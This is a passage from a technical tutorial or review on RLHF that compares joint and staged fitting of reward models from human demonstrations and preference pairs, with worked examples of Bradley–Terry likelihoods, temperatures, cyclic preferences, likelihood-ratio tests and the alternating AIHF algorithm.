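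In the example, a rater who prefers C to B produces the gradient (0, −0.269, +0.269), and a person who writes C produces (−0.279, −0.379, +0.657). The demonstration raises C more than twice as much as the comparison does. It also lowers A, which the comparison leaves unchanged, because a demonstration is modeled as a choice of C over every other response. Keeping the reference factor would change the pair's gradient to (0, −0.525, +0.525), nearly twice the Bradley–Terry value, because the factor makes a preference for C over B less probable.

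Like the demonstration term, the preference term does not determine the overall level of the reward for a prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show this for a reward that is linear in features of the prompt and response, such as the 4,096 numbers that the Mistral 7B model uses to represent a text. Fitting this reward is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. A feature with the same value for both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels, so the data contain no information about its weight.

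Zeng and colleagues state that the reward with the highest likelihood is unique once one response's reward is fixed. That holds only when the data contain enough upsets. If y⁺ wins every time it meets y⁻, then in a table of rewards, widening the gap between the two always improves the fit, so no finite reward is best. This is usual for a single prompt, because many datasets have one label per pair. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, has four responses to each of its roughly 64,000 prompts, but a strict ranking of four also contains no upsets. As with demonstrations, the size of the learned gaps then depends on the network and the length of training.

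### Temperatures

Li and colleagues divide the reward difference by β inside the sigmoid of their staged reward loss, and their softmax distribution over responses also contains r/β. One line later, they drop β from the joint preference term, as Zeng and colleagues do at the same step. It is also missing from the Bradley–Terry version, which Li and colleagues equate with the staged loss, and from the gradient used in their algorithm. Equating the two losses is correct only at β = 1. Li and colleagues include β again in the appendix, where they analyse a finite list of responses.

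The demonstration gradient in the previous section is missing a factor 1/β, which the demonstration weight w1 can absorb. But no weight can correct for the factor missing from the preference term, because that factor is inside the sigmoid, where it changes the size of the reward gap that the data imply.

For instance, the demonstrators above write C three times as often as π0 does and B exactly as often. The log-ratio between the two is 1.10, so with β = 0.1 the demonstration term implies a reward gap of 0.11. Raters with the same reward and temperature choose C 75% of the time. The printed preference term predicts 75% only at a gap of 1.10, and at a gap of 0.11 it predicts 53%. The two terms of the joint objective therefore imply reward gaps that differ by a factor of ten, even though the demonstrators and raters share the same reward.

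Restoring β inside the sigmoid would remove this conflict, but only by assuming that demonstrators and raters are equally precise. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- A writer may spend many minutes on a demonstration, while a rater may decide in seconds.
- People often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so a demonstrator's choices may follow the reward less closely than a rater's.
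- Pooling raters with different tastes makes the group look less precise than any member. If half of them see a lead of 3 for one response and the other half see a lead of 1 for its rival, the pooled choice is 61 to 39. That corresponds to a lead of only 0.45, although the average lead is 1.

The demonstrators and raters may not be people. GPT-4 generated the labels in UltraFeedback, and Li and colleagues combine them with demonstrations from other OpenAI models.

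A more careful model has a demonstrator temperature β_D and a rater temperature β_P. The gap between two responses in log(π_E/π0) is then their reward difference divided by β_D, and the log-odds of a rater's choice are the same reward difference divided by β_P. Multiplying the reward and both temperatures by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so the absolute scale cannot be learned from data. The ratio β_P/β_D can be learned if both groups share one reward. For example, if the gap between C and B in log(π_E/π0) is 1.10 and raters choose C over B 60% of the time, for log-odds of 0.41, then raters are 2.7 times as noisy as demonstrators. A developer could set β_D to 1 and fit β_P as one extra parameter. Any difference between the two groups' rewards would also affect this estimate, so a large ratio need not mean that raters are careless.

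Developers choose the β in the policy objective to control how far the policy moves from π0, and it need not describe anybody's behaviour. In the joint method, however, the demonstration gradient uses samples from the policy trained with this β, so β becomes the assumed temperature of the demonstrators. The preference term as printed fixes the raters' temperature at 1. A developer who lowers β from 1 to 0.1 to get a sharper policy therefore also assumes that demonstrators are ten times as precise as raters.

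### Raters who disagree in a cycle

Every version of the pair probability so far compares two scores, one for each response. Scores can always be put in order, so the model implies that if y₁ usually beats y₂ and y₂ usually beats y₃, then y₁ usually beats y₃. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which a group of raters violates this although each member is consistent:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
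|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| 3 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, raters 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and raters 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. In the pooled data each of these preferences has probability 2/3, and together they form a cycle. No reward can reproduce this cycle, since it would require r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁).

By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split in every comparison. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model that uses the true probabilities. A developer who watches only the loss could easily miss this small difference, even though the reward model has learned nothing from the three raters. Keeping the reference factor does not help, because the reward plus β log π0 is still a single score for each response.

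Demonstrations do not have this problem, because the softmax model can reproduce any set of positive shares. If each rater wrote down a favourite answer, the three responses would have equal shares, and the pooled data would again imply equal rewards under a uniform reference, this time with a perfect fit. Adding demonstrations to the pairs still cannot recover the cycle, because a single reward function cannot represent one.

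Zeng and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry assumption wastes data, since a developer would have to use one person's preferences to make it valid. This is too strong as a general rule, because a group can disagree without forming a cycle, and a single reward can then still capture the majority's order. They describe an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which first fits a model of the probability that one response beats another, without using a reward. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats on average, after allowing for a KL penalty on both sides. With the cycle above and a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. On a summarisation task, this method won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with the usual pipeline. However, it requires solving a harder optimisation problem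 with two opposing players. Joint learning faces a further obstacle because, without a reward, the preference model has no quantity in common with the demonstration term.

### Preferences as evidence about a target distribution

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from a different unknown. It assumes that there is an ideal language model π*, and that a rater's choices reveal which responses π* makes more likely:

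P(a beats b) = π*(a|x)^γ / ( π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ ).

The exponent γ is a positive number, typically below 1, that controls how closely choices follow the probabilities. It is unrelated to the discount factor that other papers call γ. The formula is a Bradley–Terry model with γ log π* as the reward. It does not divide by the reference model π0, which appears only during training, as an optional KL penalty.

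If π* is the softmax policy πᵣ and γ is 1, the formula is identical to the pair probability with the reference factor kept, so C still beats B with probability 0.475. At γ = 0.5 the probability is 0.488, closer to an even split. This paper therefore uses the version of the pair model that Li and colleagues derive and then drop.

It also has the same difficulty with near-duplicates. If an ideal model writes the brief thank-you note half the time and each of two warm wordings a quarter of the time, then at γ = 1 raters would have to prefer the brief note to either warm one by two to one. A smaller γ reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The paper defends the Bradley–Terry part of its assumption as conventional, concedes that it excludes cyclic preferences, and justifies the link to π* mainly by the guarantees it makes possible. Those guarantees are a reason to study the model, but they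 aren't evidence about how raters choose.

The main guarantee concerns a method that maximises the likelihood of the pairs directly over language models, without a reward model. With n pairs, the KL divergence from π* to the fitted model is at most of order

C · log(|Π|/δ) / (γ² n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of candidate models, and C measures how well the compared responses cover those that π* would write. The factor γ² gives a price for noise: halving γ quadruples the number of pairs needed for the same bound. The theorem requires that π* is among the candidates and that the rewards are bounded.

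On this basis, the paper criticises the staged pipeline. If raters follow its formula, the reward model learns γ log π*, and reinforcement learning produces a policy proportional to π0 · (π*)^(γ/β). If β is fixed, the reference model distorts the result however much data there is, and if β shrinks to zero, the policy collapses onto the responses with the highest reward. When γ = β and the target is πᵣ, the distortion is the double counting of π0 from the three-response example. The paper proposes adding an entropy bonus with weight γ, where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. In a toy experiment with a ten-token vocabulary, the corrected method approached π* as data grew, while the standard one levelled off. But the preferences in that experiment came from the paper's own formula. If raters instead follow Bradley–Terry with a reward r, and the aim is the KL-regularised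 policy for r, the standard objective needs no correction.

Results on real data are less clear. The paper compares its likelihood method with DPO, which subtracts the log-probabilities under π0 before comparing the two responses and so corresponds to Bradley–Terry in r. On Reddit summaries, which GPT-4 judged against the human references, the likelihood method won 49.1% of the time and DPO 47.3% with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and 59.0% and 55.6% with a 6.9-billion-parameter one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback, the two methods scored about the same on MT-Bench (8.30 and 8.32), but the likelihood method led on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 53.2% to 44.7% after correction for length.

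These results do not show that raters follow the formula with π*, because an explicit KL penalty could also explain the gains. The likelihood method was trained with this penalty on the model's own samples, and DPO was not. In the summarisation runs, the likelihood method ended at about half DPO's divergence from the reference model. A direct test would hold the penalty fixed and measure how well each formula predicts the choices of new raters.

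*Beyond RLHF* uses no demonstrations. Its preference pairs determine γ log π* up to a constant for each prompt, so they cannot separate a sharply peaked target with noisy raters from a flatter target with precise ones, and the developer has to choose γ. If demonstrations were samples from π*, they would directly reveal how peaked the target is, and γ could then be estimated from the pairs. Here γ is another form of the ratio between demonstrator and rater temperatures. The demonstration and preference likelihoods would also share one unknown distribution, with no reference model in either, but this requires the doubtful assumption that raters prefer whatever the ideal model is more likely to write.

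## Adding the two likelihoods and comparing the result with the staged pipeline

Researchers in robotics and game playing combined demonstrations with preference pairs several years before the joint method for language models appeared. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. The agent first imitated a human player, and the researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In one version they added automatic pairs, in which a clip from a demonstration beat a clip of the agent's early play. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had 15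 people teach a robot arm. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, estimated a probability distribution over the weights from each person's demonstrations, and narrowed it by asking the person to compare movements that the system had chosen to be informative. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, also started from demonstrations and refined the result with comparison questions of this kind. Li and colleagues object that these Bayesian methods, unlike their own, need carefully selected features and newly generated questions, which are expensive to put to people.

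### The joint objective and the weight that the counts imply

Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the probability of a reward by the likelihood of that observation. The order of the observations has no effect on the final product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If all rewards start out equally probable, the most probable one therefore maximises

Σ log πᵣ(y|x) over the demonstrations + Σ log P(y⁺ beats y⁻) over the preference pairs.

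Write |D| for the number of demonstrations and |P| for the number of pairs. The demonstration term L1 and the preference term L2 are averages, so the sum equals |D|·L1 + |P|·L2. Dividing by |P| does not move the maximum, and it gives the joint objective

w1·L1 + L2, with w1 = |D|/|P|.

In their main text, Li and colleagues say only that w1 reflects the relative size of the two datasets. Their appendix sums over data points, which fixes w1 at the ratio of demonstrations to pairs. Their larger experiment has about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 pairs, so this ratio is 3.4. Setting w1 to 1 would count each demonstration as 0.29 of an observation. For a simplified version of the method, however, the weights they tried were 0.01 and below.

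The weight implied by the counts assumes that the data points are independent, but pairs taken from the same ranking are not. InstructGPT's developers had about 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 ranked prompts. If every ranking covered four responses, splitting them into pairs would give 198,000 pairs and a weight of 0.07. Treating all six pairs from a ranking as separate evidence overstates how much the raters contributed, because under the softmax model a ranking of four is three choices: the best of four, the best of the remaining three and the better of the last two. That makes 99,000 choices and a weight of 0.13.

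A demonstration's likelihood already accounts for its being a choice among many responses, so it needs no extra weight for that. Suppose that N responses are equally good and the reference is uniform. A standard large-sample calculation shows that one demonstration then carries as much information about the reward gaps as 2(N − 1)/N comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. That is one comparison for two responses, 1.33 for three and 1.96 for fifty. A demonstration is more informative when writers are reliable. If a writer always produces the best of fifty responses, one answer establishes what an equally reliable rater would need 49 comparisons to establish. Palan and colleagues built their method on this difference, describing preference queries as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. They gave the two sources separate temperatures to reflect it, whereas Li and colleagues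 use one.

The joint objective also constrains the policy in the demonstration term to be optimal for the reward being fitted, so every change in the reward changes the policy. When w1 = 0, the demonstration term drops out, and the developer can fit the reward to the pairs first and train the policy afterwards. Li and colleagues identify these two steps with the reward-modelling and reinforcement learning stages of the usual pipeline. Zeng and colleagues ask why developers need separate stages, given that both datasets enter through a likelihood of the same kind of reward.

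### When there is a single best reward

For one prompt with a finite list of responses, the reward can be a table with one number per response. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is then r/β minus log Z, plus a constant. This is concave in the rewards because log Z is convex, and log σ is concave too. The joint objective is therefore concave, so every local maximum is a global maximum.

Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the combined likelihood unchanged. Li and colleagues remove this freedom by fixing the reward of one response, and they state that the solution is then unique. This is correct if a finite best reward exists, because the demonstration term curves downwards in every direction except that of adding a constant to all rewards. But a finite best reward need not exist. Suppose that writers produce only response A, and that raters compare only C with D, each of which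 wins some of the time. These comparisons determine the gap between C and D, but nobody ever chose either over A. Lowering both rewards by the same amount therefore always improves the fit, and the probability of C and D goes to zero.

The joint fit gives finite reward gaps exactly when every response either appears among the demonstrations or has beaten a demonstrated response, directly or through a chain of wins. The condition is stricter without demonstrations, because a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other. For example, if raters always choose C over A, the pairs alone imply an infinite gap between them, but the joint fit gives a finite gap if some writers produce A.

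No real prompt satisfies the condition, because people have written or compared only a tiny fraction of its possible responses. In practice, the reward has to be a function with shared parameters. If that function is linear in features, demonstrations can determine weights that the pairs do not. For instance, if raters only compared responses of equal length, the weight on length would come from the demonstrations alone, because the demonstration likelihood compares the writer's response with responses of every length. The objective is concave with a linear reward but not with a neural network, so two training runs of a network may end at different rewards that fit the data about equally well.

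### Both policies from counts

The comparison with the staged pipeline is easiest for one prompt, a finite list of responses and a uniform reference. Let nᵢ be the number of demonstrations of response i, Wᵢ the number of comparisons it won, and mᵢⱼ the number of comparisons between i and j. Write pᵢ for the probability πᵣ that the fitted reward gives to response i. Setting the derivative of the joint objective with respect to rᵢ to zero gives

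nᵢ + Wᵢ = |D|·pᵢ + Σⱼ mᵢⱼ · pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ).

The left side is the number of times that people chose response i, as writers or as raters. The right side is the number of times that the fitted reward predicts they would. Dividing by the factor that multiplies pᵢ gives the form that Li and colleagues report:

pᵢ = (nᵢ + Wᵢ) / ( |D| + Σⱼ mᵢⱼ/(pᵢ + pⱼ) ).

The unknown probabilities also appear on the right side of the equation, so with three or more responses we solve it iteratively. We start from equal probabilities, compute the right side, rescale the results to add up to one, and repeat with the new values until they stop changing.

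In the staged pipeline, SFT with a flexible enough model copies the demonstrators' shares nᵢ/|D|. Those shares are the softmax of an implicit reward r_D, equal to β times their logarithm. Reward modelling fits a second reward, r_P, to the pairs. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the SFT probabilities by exp(r_P/β), so the final policy is

πᵢ ∝ exp( (r_D + r_P)/β ).

The staged pipeline therefore adds two rewards that it has fitted separately, while the joint method fits one reward to the combined evidence.

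### Li and colleagues' case with two responses

With only two responses, p₁ + p₂ = 1, and the joint formula pools the counts: p₁ = (n₁ + W₁)/(|D| + |P|). Li and colleagues set β to 1 and work through two datasets in which the responses are equally good, so each should have probability 0.5.

| Demonstrations of each response | Comparisons won by each | Joint | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 6 and 4 | 0.509 | 0.600 |
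| 6 and 4 | 50 and 50 | 0.509 | 0.600 |

In the first row, the pooled count is 56 out of 110. The staged pipeline multiplies odds of 1 from SFT by odds of 1.5 from the pairs, so ten noisy comparisons outweigh a hundred demonstrations. In the second row, the hundred comparisons cannot correct the error from the small set of demonstrations, because the KL penalty ties the policy to the SFT model and the pairs provide no reward for moving away from it. Li and colleagues say that with very unequal datasets, the joint policy approaches the one fitted to the larger dataset alone.

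The calculation behind these numbers assumes that each comparison is as trustworthy as each demonstration. If the demonstrators were careless and the raters careful, the ten comparisons might deserve more weight than the joint method gives them. The Reddit summaries in the first section are a practical example, since there were over 120,000 of them and raters usually preferred a trained model's output to them.

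For two responses with a shared reward, the joint estimate has variance p(1 − p)/(|D| + |P|), where p is the true probability. The variance is larger with one source alone, at p(1 − p)/|D| for demonstrations and p(1 − p)/|P| for pairs. With 100 demonstrations, 10 pairs and p = 0.5, the standard deviations are 0.048 for the joint estimate, 0.050 for demonstrations alone and 0.158 for pairs alone. Most of the precision comes from the demonstrations because there are ten times as many of them.

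Li and colleagues compare variance against these single-source policies, so the staged policy needs its own calculation. Its log-odds are the sum of two estimated log-odds, so their variances add. Each variance is roughly 1/(n·p(1 − p)) for n observations, which gives 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44 for the staged policy and 0.036 for the joint one. Converted back to probabilities, the standard deviations are about 0.17 and 0.048. The argument for the joint method is therefore sound with respect to variance, because the joint method uses the larger dataset to steady the estimate, while the staged policy carries the noise of both datasets.

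### The weighted average is exact only for two responses

To extend the variance argument to longer lists, Li and colleagues rewrite the joint policy as a weighted average of the demonstration-only policy and the preference-only policy. The rewriting contains an error. Let q be the preference-only policy. The condition for the best fit to the pairs says that

Wᵢ = qᵢ · Σⱼ mᵢⱼ/(qᵢ + qⱼ).

The sum in this equation depends on q, but the rewritten formula replaces q in that sum with the joint policy p, and the two policies generally differ. The replacement doesn't change the result when there are two responses, because q₁ + q₂ and p₁ + p₂ both equal 1, but it usually does when there are three or more.

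For example, suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, which appear 60, 20 and 20 times in 100 demonstrations. Each pair of responses is compared 20 times. A and B split their comparisons evenly, and C beats each of them 15 times to 5. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the policies are as follows.

| Policy | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1 |
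| Pairs only | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 1 |
| Joint, exact | 0.487 | 0.209 | 0.304 | 1 |
| Joint, by the weighted average | 0.460 | 0.200 | 0.356 | 1.016 |
| Staged | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 1 |

The weighted average overstates the probability of C by about a sixth, and its values do not add up to one. Response B shows most clearly that the joint policy is not an average. Each source alone gives B a probability of 0.2, so any average would also be 0.2, but the exact joint policy gives it 0.209.

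Joint fitting still reduces variance for long lists, but for a different reason. When one reward governs both the demonstrations and the preference pairs, the statistical information in the two datasets adds up. In large samples, an estimate that uses all of this information is at least as precise as one that uses only part of it. Like the two-response formula, this argument requires a shared reward.

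### Calibration or reward

In the examples with equal rewards, any departure from 0.5 looks like an error, but these examples don't measure whether it makes the answers worse. If two responses are equally good, a policy that writes one of them 60% of the time gives answers of the same quality as a policy that writes it half the time.

The comparison changes when one response has a higher reward than the other. Suppose the difference is 1, β = 1, the reference is uniform, and demonstrators and raters follow the same reward. With unlimited data, SFT learns to write the better response σ(1) = 73% of the time. Training on the pairs gives a reward gap of 1, and reinforcement learning adds this to the gap already in the SFT policy. The staged policy is then the softmax of twice the true reward, so it writes the better response σ(2) = 88% of the time, compared with 73% for the joint policy.

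The staged policy is thus a worse description of how people choose. *Beyond RLHF* criticised the staged pipeline for the same kind of double counting. But an assistant's task is to write good answers, and the staged policy writes the better answer more often, with an average reward of 0.88 compared with 0.73. If a rater from the same population compared one answer from each policy, picking at random when they were identical, the rater would choose the staged policy's answer about 53% of the time. The distortion would therefore count as an improvement in human evaluations.

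Zeng and colleagues similarly point out that minimising the SFT loss produces a policy that covers everything the demonstrators do, while a developer may prefer one that concentrates on some of their behaviour. With a uniform reference and consistent data, the joint method reproduces the demonstrators' mix, including the 27% of answers that are worse.

A developer can sharpen the joint policy by training it against the finished reward with a lower β. With a learned gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the policy writes the better response σ(1/0.5) = 88% of the time, the same rate as the staged policy. β has to be lowered after the reward is fitted, because halving it in both likelihoods would also halve the fitted rewards and leave the policy at 73%. Sharpening also makes errors in the reward more harmful. According to Liu and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from exploiting weaknesses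 in the reward model, and a lower β weakens that protection.

Halving β at the end makes the joint policy as sharp as the staged one, so the two can be compared fairly on finite data. With 100 demonstrations, 10 comparisons and a true gap of 1, both policies write the better response about 87% of the time, averaged over possible datasets. The standard deviation across datasets is about 0.085 for the staged policy and 0.045 for the joint one. Joint fitting therefore gives no extra reward on average in this case, but its result varies only about half as much. This advantage is smaller than it appeared from the original contrast between 0.509 and 0.6, though a developer who trains only one model would still value it.

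### The choice of reference model

In these calculations, the staged pipeline penalises departures from the SFT model, while the joint method in the count analysis has a uniform reference. Li and colleagues' actual algorithm also penalises the joint policy for departing from an initial policy, which in their language-model experiments has already gone through SFT. In those experiments, the demonstrations therefore enter twice, through the reference and through the demonstration term.

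Repeating the two-response calculation with the SFT model as reference changes one row of the table. When the demonstrations are split 6 to 4 and the comparisons 50 to 50, the SFT reference gives the first response probability 0.6. A reward gap of zero now fits both datasets perfectly, because the policy equals the demonstrators' shares and the predicted comparison is an even split. The joint policy therefore gives the first response probability 0.6, as the staged policy does. The hundred comparisons do not correct the imbalance in the ten demonstrations, because the reference already reproduces it without a reward gap. In the other row the SFT model is itself uniform, so the joint result remains 0.509.

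When SFT copies the demonstrators exactly, maximising the demonstration term is equivalent to minimising KL(π0 ‖ πᵣ), so the term penalises any reward that would move the policy away from the SFT model. This helps in the first row, because the ten comparisons suggest a gap that does not exist and the penalty shrinks the estimated gap.

With unlimited consistent data and a true gap of 1, the SFT model already writes the better response 73% of the time. The demonstration term is then best fit by an additional gap of zero, and the preference pairs by a gap of 1. At w1 = 1, the joint fit settles on a gap of 0.56, and the resulting policy writes the better response 83% of the time. A smaller w1 moves this figure towards the staged policy's 88%, and a larger one moves it back towards SFT's 73%. The weight therefore controls how far the policy departs from SFT, and there is no particular reason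 to set it to the ratio of dataset sizes. This may be one reason why a weight far below that ratio can work in practice.

Real SFT models copy the demonstrations imperfectly, so the demonstration term keeps some information. The count analysis assumes that the reference has used none of the demonstrations, which is the most favourable case for the joint method.

### Responses that the demonstrations do not cover

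Li and colleagues also simulate a prompt with 50 possible responses. They draw 2,000 demonstrations from only the first 45 and generate 200 comparisons for every pair of the 50. SFT gives the last five responses zero probability. Reinforcement learning cannot change that, because zero times any exp(r/β) is still zero. The staged policy therefore spreads their share over the other 45, while the joint policy stays close to the true distribution.

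The rewards in this simulation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, evaluated at points between 0.02 and 1. The curve is nearly flat over that range, with rewards between 0.1933 and 0.1995, a difference of 0.006. At β = 1, the best response is therefore only 0.6% more probable than the worst under the true policy, and all 50 have probabilities very close to 0.02. The five missing responses have below-average rewards, so a policy spread evenly over the other 45 earns slightly more reward than one that covers all 50. The simulation measures coverage, so it is of little use to a developer who cares about quality.

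The comparisons also determine nearly all of the joint fit. The 50 responses form 1,225 pairs, which give 245,000 comparisons against 2,000 demonstrations, so the count-implied weight is 0.008. A reward fitted to the comparisons alone, with a uniform reference, would cover the missing responses just as well. The demonstration term wrongly lowers the probability of the five missing responses, because its likelihood treats them as responses the writers could have produced but chose to avoid. With 2,000 demonstrations, each missing response's probability falls by only about 2% relative to the others. With 200,000, the joint policy would give a missing response less than half the probability of a covered one. Joint fitting therefore handles gaps in the demonstrations only when there are enough comparisons to outweigh the demonstration term.

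The case for the joint method is stronger when the simulated responses differ in quality. Suppose that the five missing responses are two points better than the rest. At β = 1, the true policy gives them a combined probability of 45%. With the same amounts of data, the joint method gives them about 41%, and tabular SFT followed by reinforcement learning gives them zero. Li and colleagues warn that the staged pipeline can miss the best answers in this way.

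The exact zeros come from treating SFT as a table of counts. A neural language model ends in a softmax, which gives every token, and therefore every response, some positive probability. If the SFT model gave each missing response a probability of 0.001, reinforcement learning would multiply it by e² relative to the others, and the five together would reach about 4%, still far below 45%. To match a covered response's probability, a missing one would need a reward lead of about 3 points at β = 1, or a smaller lead at a lower β. The problem is therefore milder in practice than in the table, but it remains.

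The joint method's success here depends on its uniform reference. If it used the same SFT model as its reference, its policy would also give the missing responses about 4%, because the reference would keep their probability low however well the reward was fitted. A uniform reference would not work for a language model, since almost all token sequences are nonsense and the policy needs the reference to stay near fluent text. To improve coverage with either method, a developer would have to broaden the reference model or weaken the penalty.

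### Testing whether one reward fits both sources

Every advantage of joint fitting depends on a single reward governing both datasets. Earlier work describes cases where this is doubtful. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did, so a reward inferred from their driving would have been wrong for the car. In the Atari game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations made the agent worse, which they attribute to the expert's relatively poor play. A developer should test the assumption before relying on the joint fit.

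A likelihood-ratio test does this for a finite list of responses. Fit one reward to the demonstrations alone and another to the pairs alone, and add their two log-likelihoods. Then fit one reward to both sources and take its total log-likelihood. The joint fit can never be better than the separate fits. The test statistic is twice the shortfall:

Λ = 2 · ( best log-likelihood with two rewards − best log-likelihood with one reward ).

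If the sources share a reward and the samples are large, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom for N responses. This is because two separate tables have 2(N − 1) free rewards, after fixing one response's reward in each, and a shared table has N − 1. For two responses, Λ exceeds 3.84 5% of the time when the reward is shared.

In the first example from Li and colleagues, the separate fits give the first response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, with a total log-likelihood of −76.045. The joint fit at 0.509 gives −76.228, so Λ is 0.37, far below 3.84. A value at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time, so the data give no reason to doubt a shared reward, and pooling is justified. But the test has little power with only ten comparisons. Raters would have to choose the first response nine times out of ten for the test to detect a conflict, since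 eight out of ten gives a Λ of 3.5. Λ grows in proportion to the data, so the same percentages with a hundred times as many observations would give 37, and a developer should then conclude that the sources disagree.

The three-response example clearly fails the test, with a Λ of 23.2 against a 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. Writers produced A three times as often as C, but raters preferred C to A three times out of four. The joint policy of (0.487, 0.209, 0.304) wrongly predicts that raters will choose A over C 62% of the time. Giving raters their own temperature does not fix this, because no temperature can reverse the order of two responses. The best such model treats raters as choosing at random, and its Λ of 10.5 is still above the threshold of 3.84 for the one remaining degree of freedom. The exact joint solution is a valid maximum here, but training on it would be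 a mistake.

A large Λ can have several causes. Demonstrators and raters may want different things. They may want the same thing but violate the choice model, for instance because demonstrations are split among near-identical wordings, as with the thank-you notes. Or the reference in the demonstration term may poorly describe what writers produce by default. Before dropping one of the datasets, a developer would need to look at the responses on which the separate fits disagree most.

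Nobody can run the exact test on a language model, because the demonstration likelihood contains the normaliser Z and the chi-squared threshold assumes many more data points than parameters. For a rougher check, a developer can train one reward model on the preference pairs and another, with the same architecture, on the pairs and demonstrations together, then compare how well they predict raters' choices on pairs kept out of training. If both sources reflect the same reward, adding the demonstrations should improve the predictions or leave them unchanged. If the predictions get worse, and worsen further as w1 rises, the demonstrations are pulling the reward away from what the raters prefer.

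## Training a reward model and a policy in alternation

A developer can compute the joint reward from counts when there are only a few possible responses. A language model has far too many, so the developer has to improve the reward by gradient steps. Each step on the demonstration term needs samples from the policy that is optimal for the current reward, and that policy changes whenever the reward does. AIHF therefore alternates between training the reward model and training the policy.

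### Why the objective has two levels

The preference term depends on the reward directly, through the scores of two known responses. The demonstration term depends on it indirectly. It is the log-probability of a demonstration under πᵣ, and πᵣ is itself the solution of an optimisation problem that contains r. Li and colleagues therefore state the joint objective as one problem inside another:

maximise over r: w1 · L1(πᵣ) + L2(r),

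where πᵣ is the policy that earns the most reward after the KL penalty.

This is a bi-level optimisation problem, and such problems are usually hard to solve. Computing the gradient of the outer objective requires the derivative of the inner solution with respect to the reward parameters. Finding that derivative generally requires inverting the Hessian of the inner problem, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per policy parameter. For a policy with seven billion parameters, the Hessian would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries.

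AIHF needs no Hessian, because the demonstration gradient derived from the softmax solution requires only samples from πᵣ. But πᵣ can't be obtained exactly for a language model, so Li and colleagues sample from the current policy after some reinforcement learning on the current reward. The accuracy of the gradient therefore depends on how close that policy is to πᵣ.

### One round of the loop

Each round has four steps:

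1. Improve the policy on the current reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO, keeping the KL penalty.
2. Draw a demonstration y_D, a response y_π from the improved policy, and a preference pair (y⁺, y⁻).
3. Form the combined gradient, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that y⁺ wins:
   g = w1 · [ ∇r(x, y_D) − ∇r(x, y_π) ] + (1 − P) · [ ∇r(x′, y⁺) − ∇r(x′, y⁻) ].
4. Move the reward parameters a small step in the direction of g.

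The demonstration and the policy response should answer the same prompt. Li and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't specify this, but the version in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues does. The overall level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt, so comparing responses to different prompts would add noise to every update.

Alternation can also correct errors in the reward model that the policy learns to exploit. If the reward model is trained first and then frozen, the policy may learn to produce a kind of text that the reward model overrates, and the error remains. With alternation, that text appears among the policy's samples, and the next reward update lowers its score. However, this correction comes only from the demonstration term, because the preference pairs are fixed in advance, so it would be weak with a demonstration weight of 0.01.

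### One update in the three-response example

Suppose π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the rewards are (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. An exact policy step then gives (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). The data for this round are one demonstration of C and one pair in which C beat B. With w1 = 1, the gradients already worked out for the demonstration, (−0.279, −0.379, 0.657), and for the pair, (0, −0.269, 0.269), add up to (−0.279, −0.647, 0.926). A step of size 0.1 changes the rewards to (−0.028, 0.935, 2.093), and the optimal policy for these rewards is (0.270, 0.354, 0.376). The probability of C rises from 0.343 to 0.376, whereas the demonstration alone would have raised it to 0.366 and the pair alone to 0.353. The predicted chance that a rater prefers C to B also rises, from 0.731 to 0.761.

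This calculation averages over all the responses the policy might write. The algorithm samples only one, so the actual update depends on that sample.

| Policy response | Chance of drawing it | Combined gradient | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.279 | (−1, −0.269, 1.269) | 0.386 |
| B | 0.379 | (0, −1.269, 1.269) | 0.389 |
| C | 0.343 | (0, −0.269, 0.269) | 0.353 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is again 0.376. When the policy writes C, its response equals the demonstration, so the demonstration part cancels and only the pair has an effect. A real language model will very rarely match the demonstration exactly, but a good policy will often write something similar, and then the two reward gradients largely cancel.

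The optimal policy for the new reward writes C with probability 0.376, but the actual policy still writes C with probability 0.343 until the next round of reinforcement learning updates the policy. If that round is too short, the policy falls behind the reward.

### The minimax form

The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues rewrites the two-level problem as a contest between the reward and the policy over a single quantity. For a demonstration y of prompt x, the problem is

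max over r, min over π: r(x, y) − E[ r(x, y′) ] + β KL(π ‖ π0),

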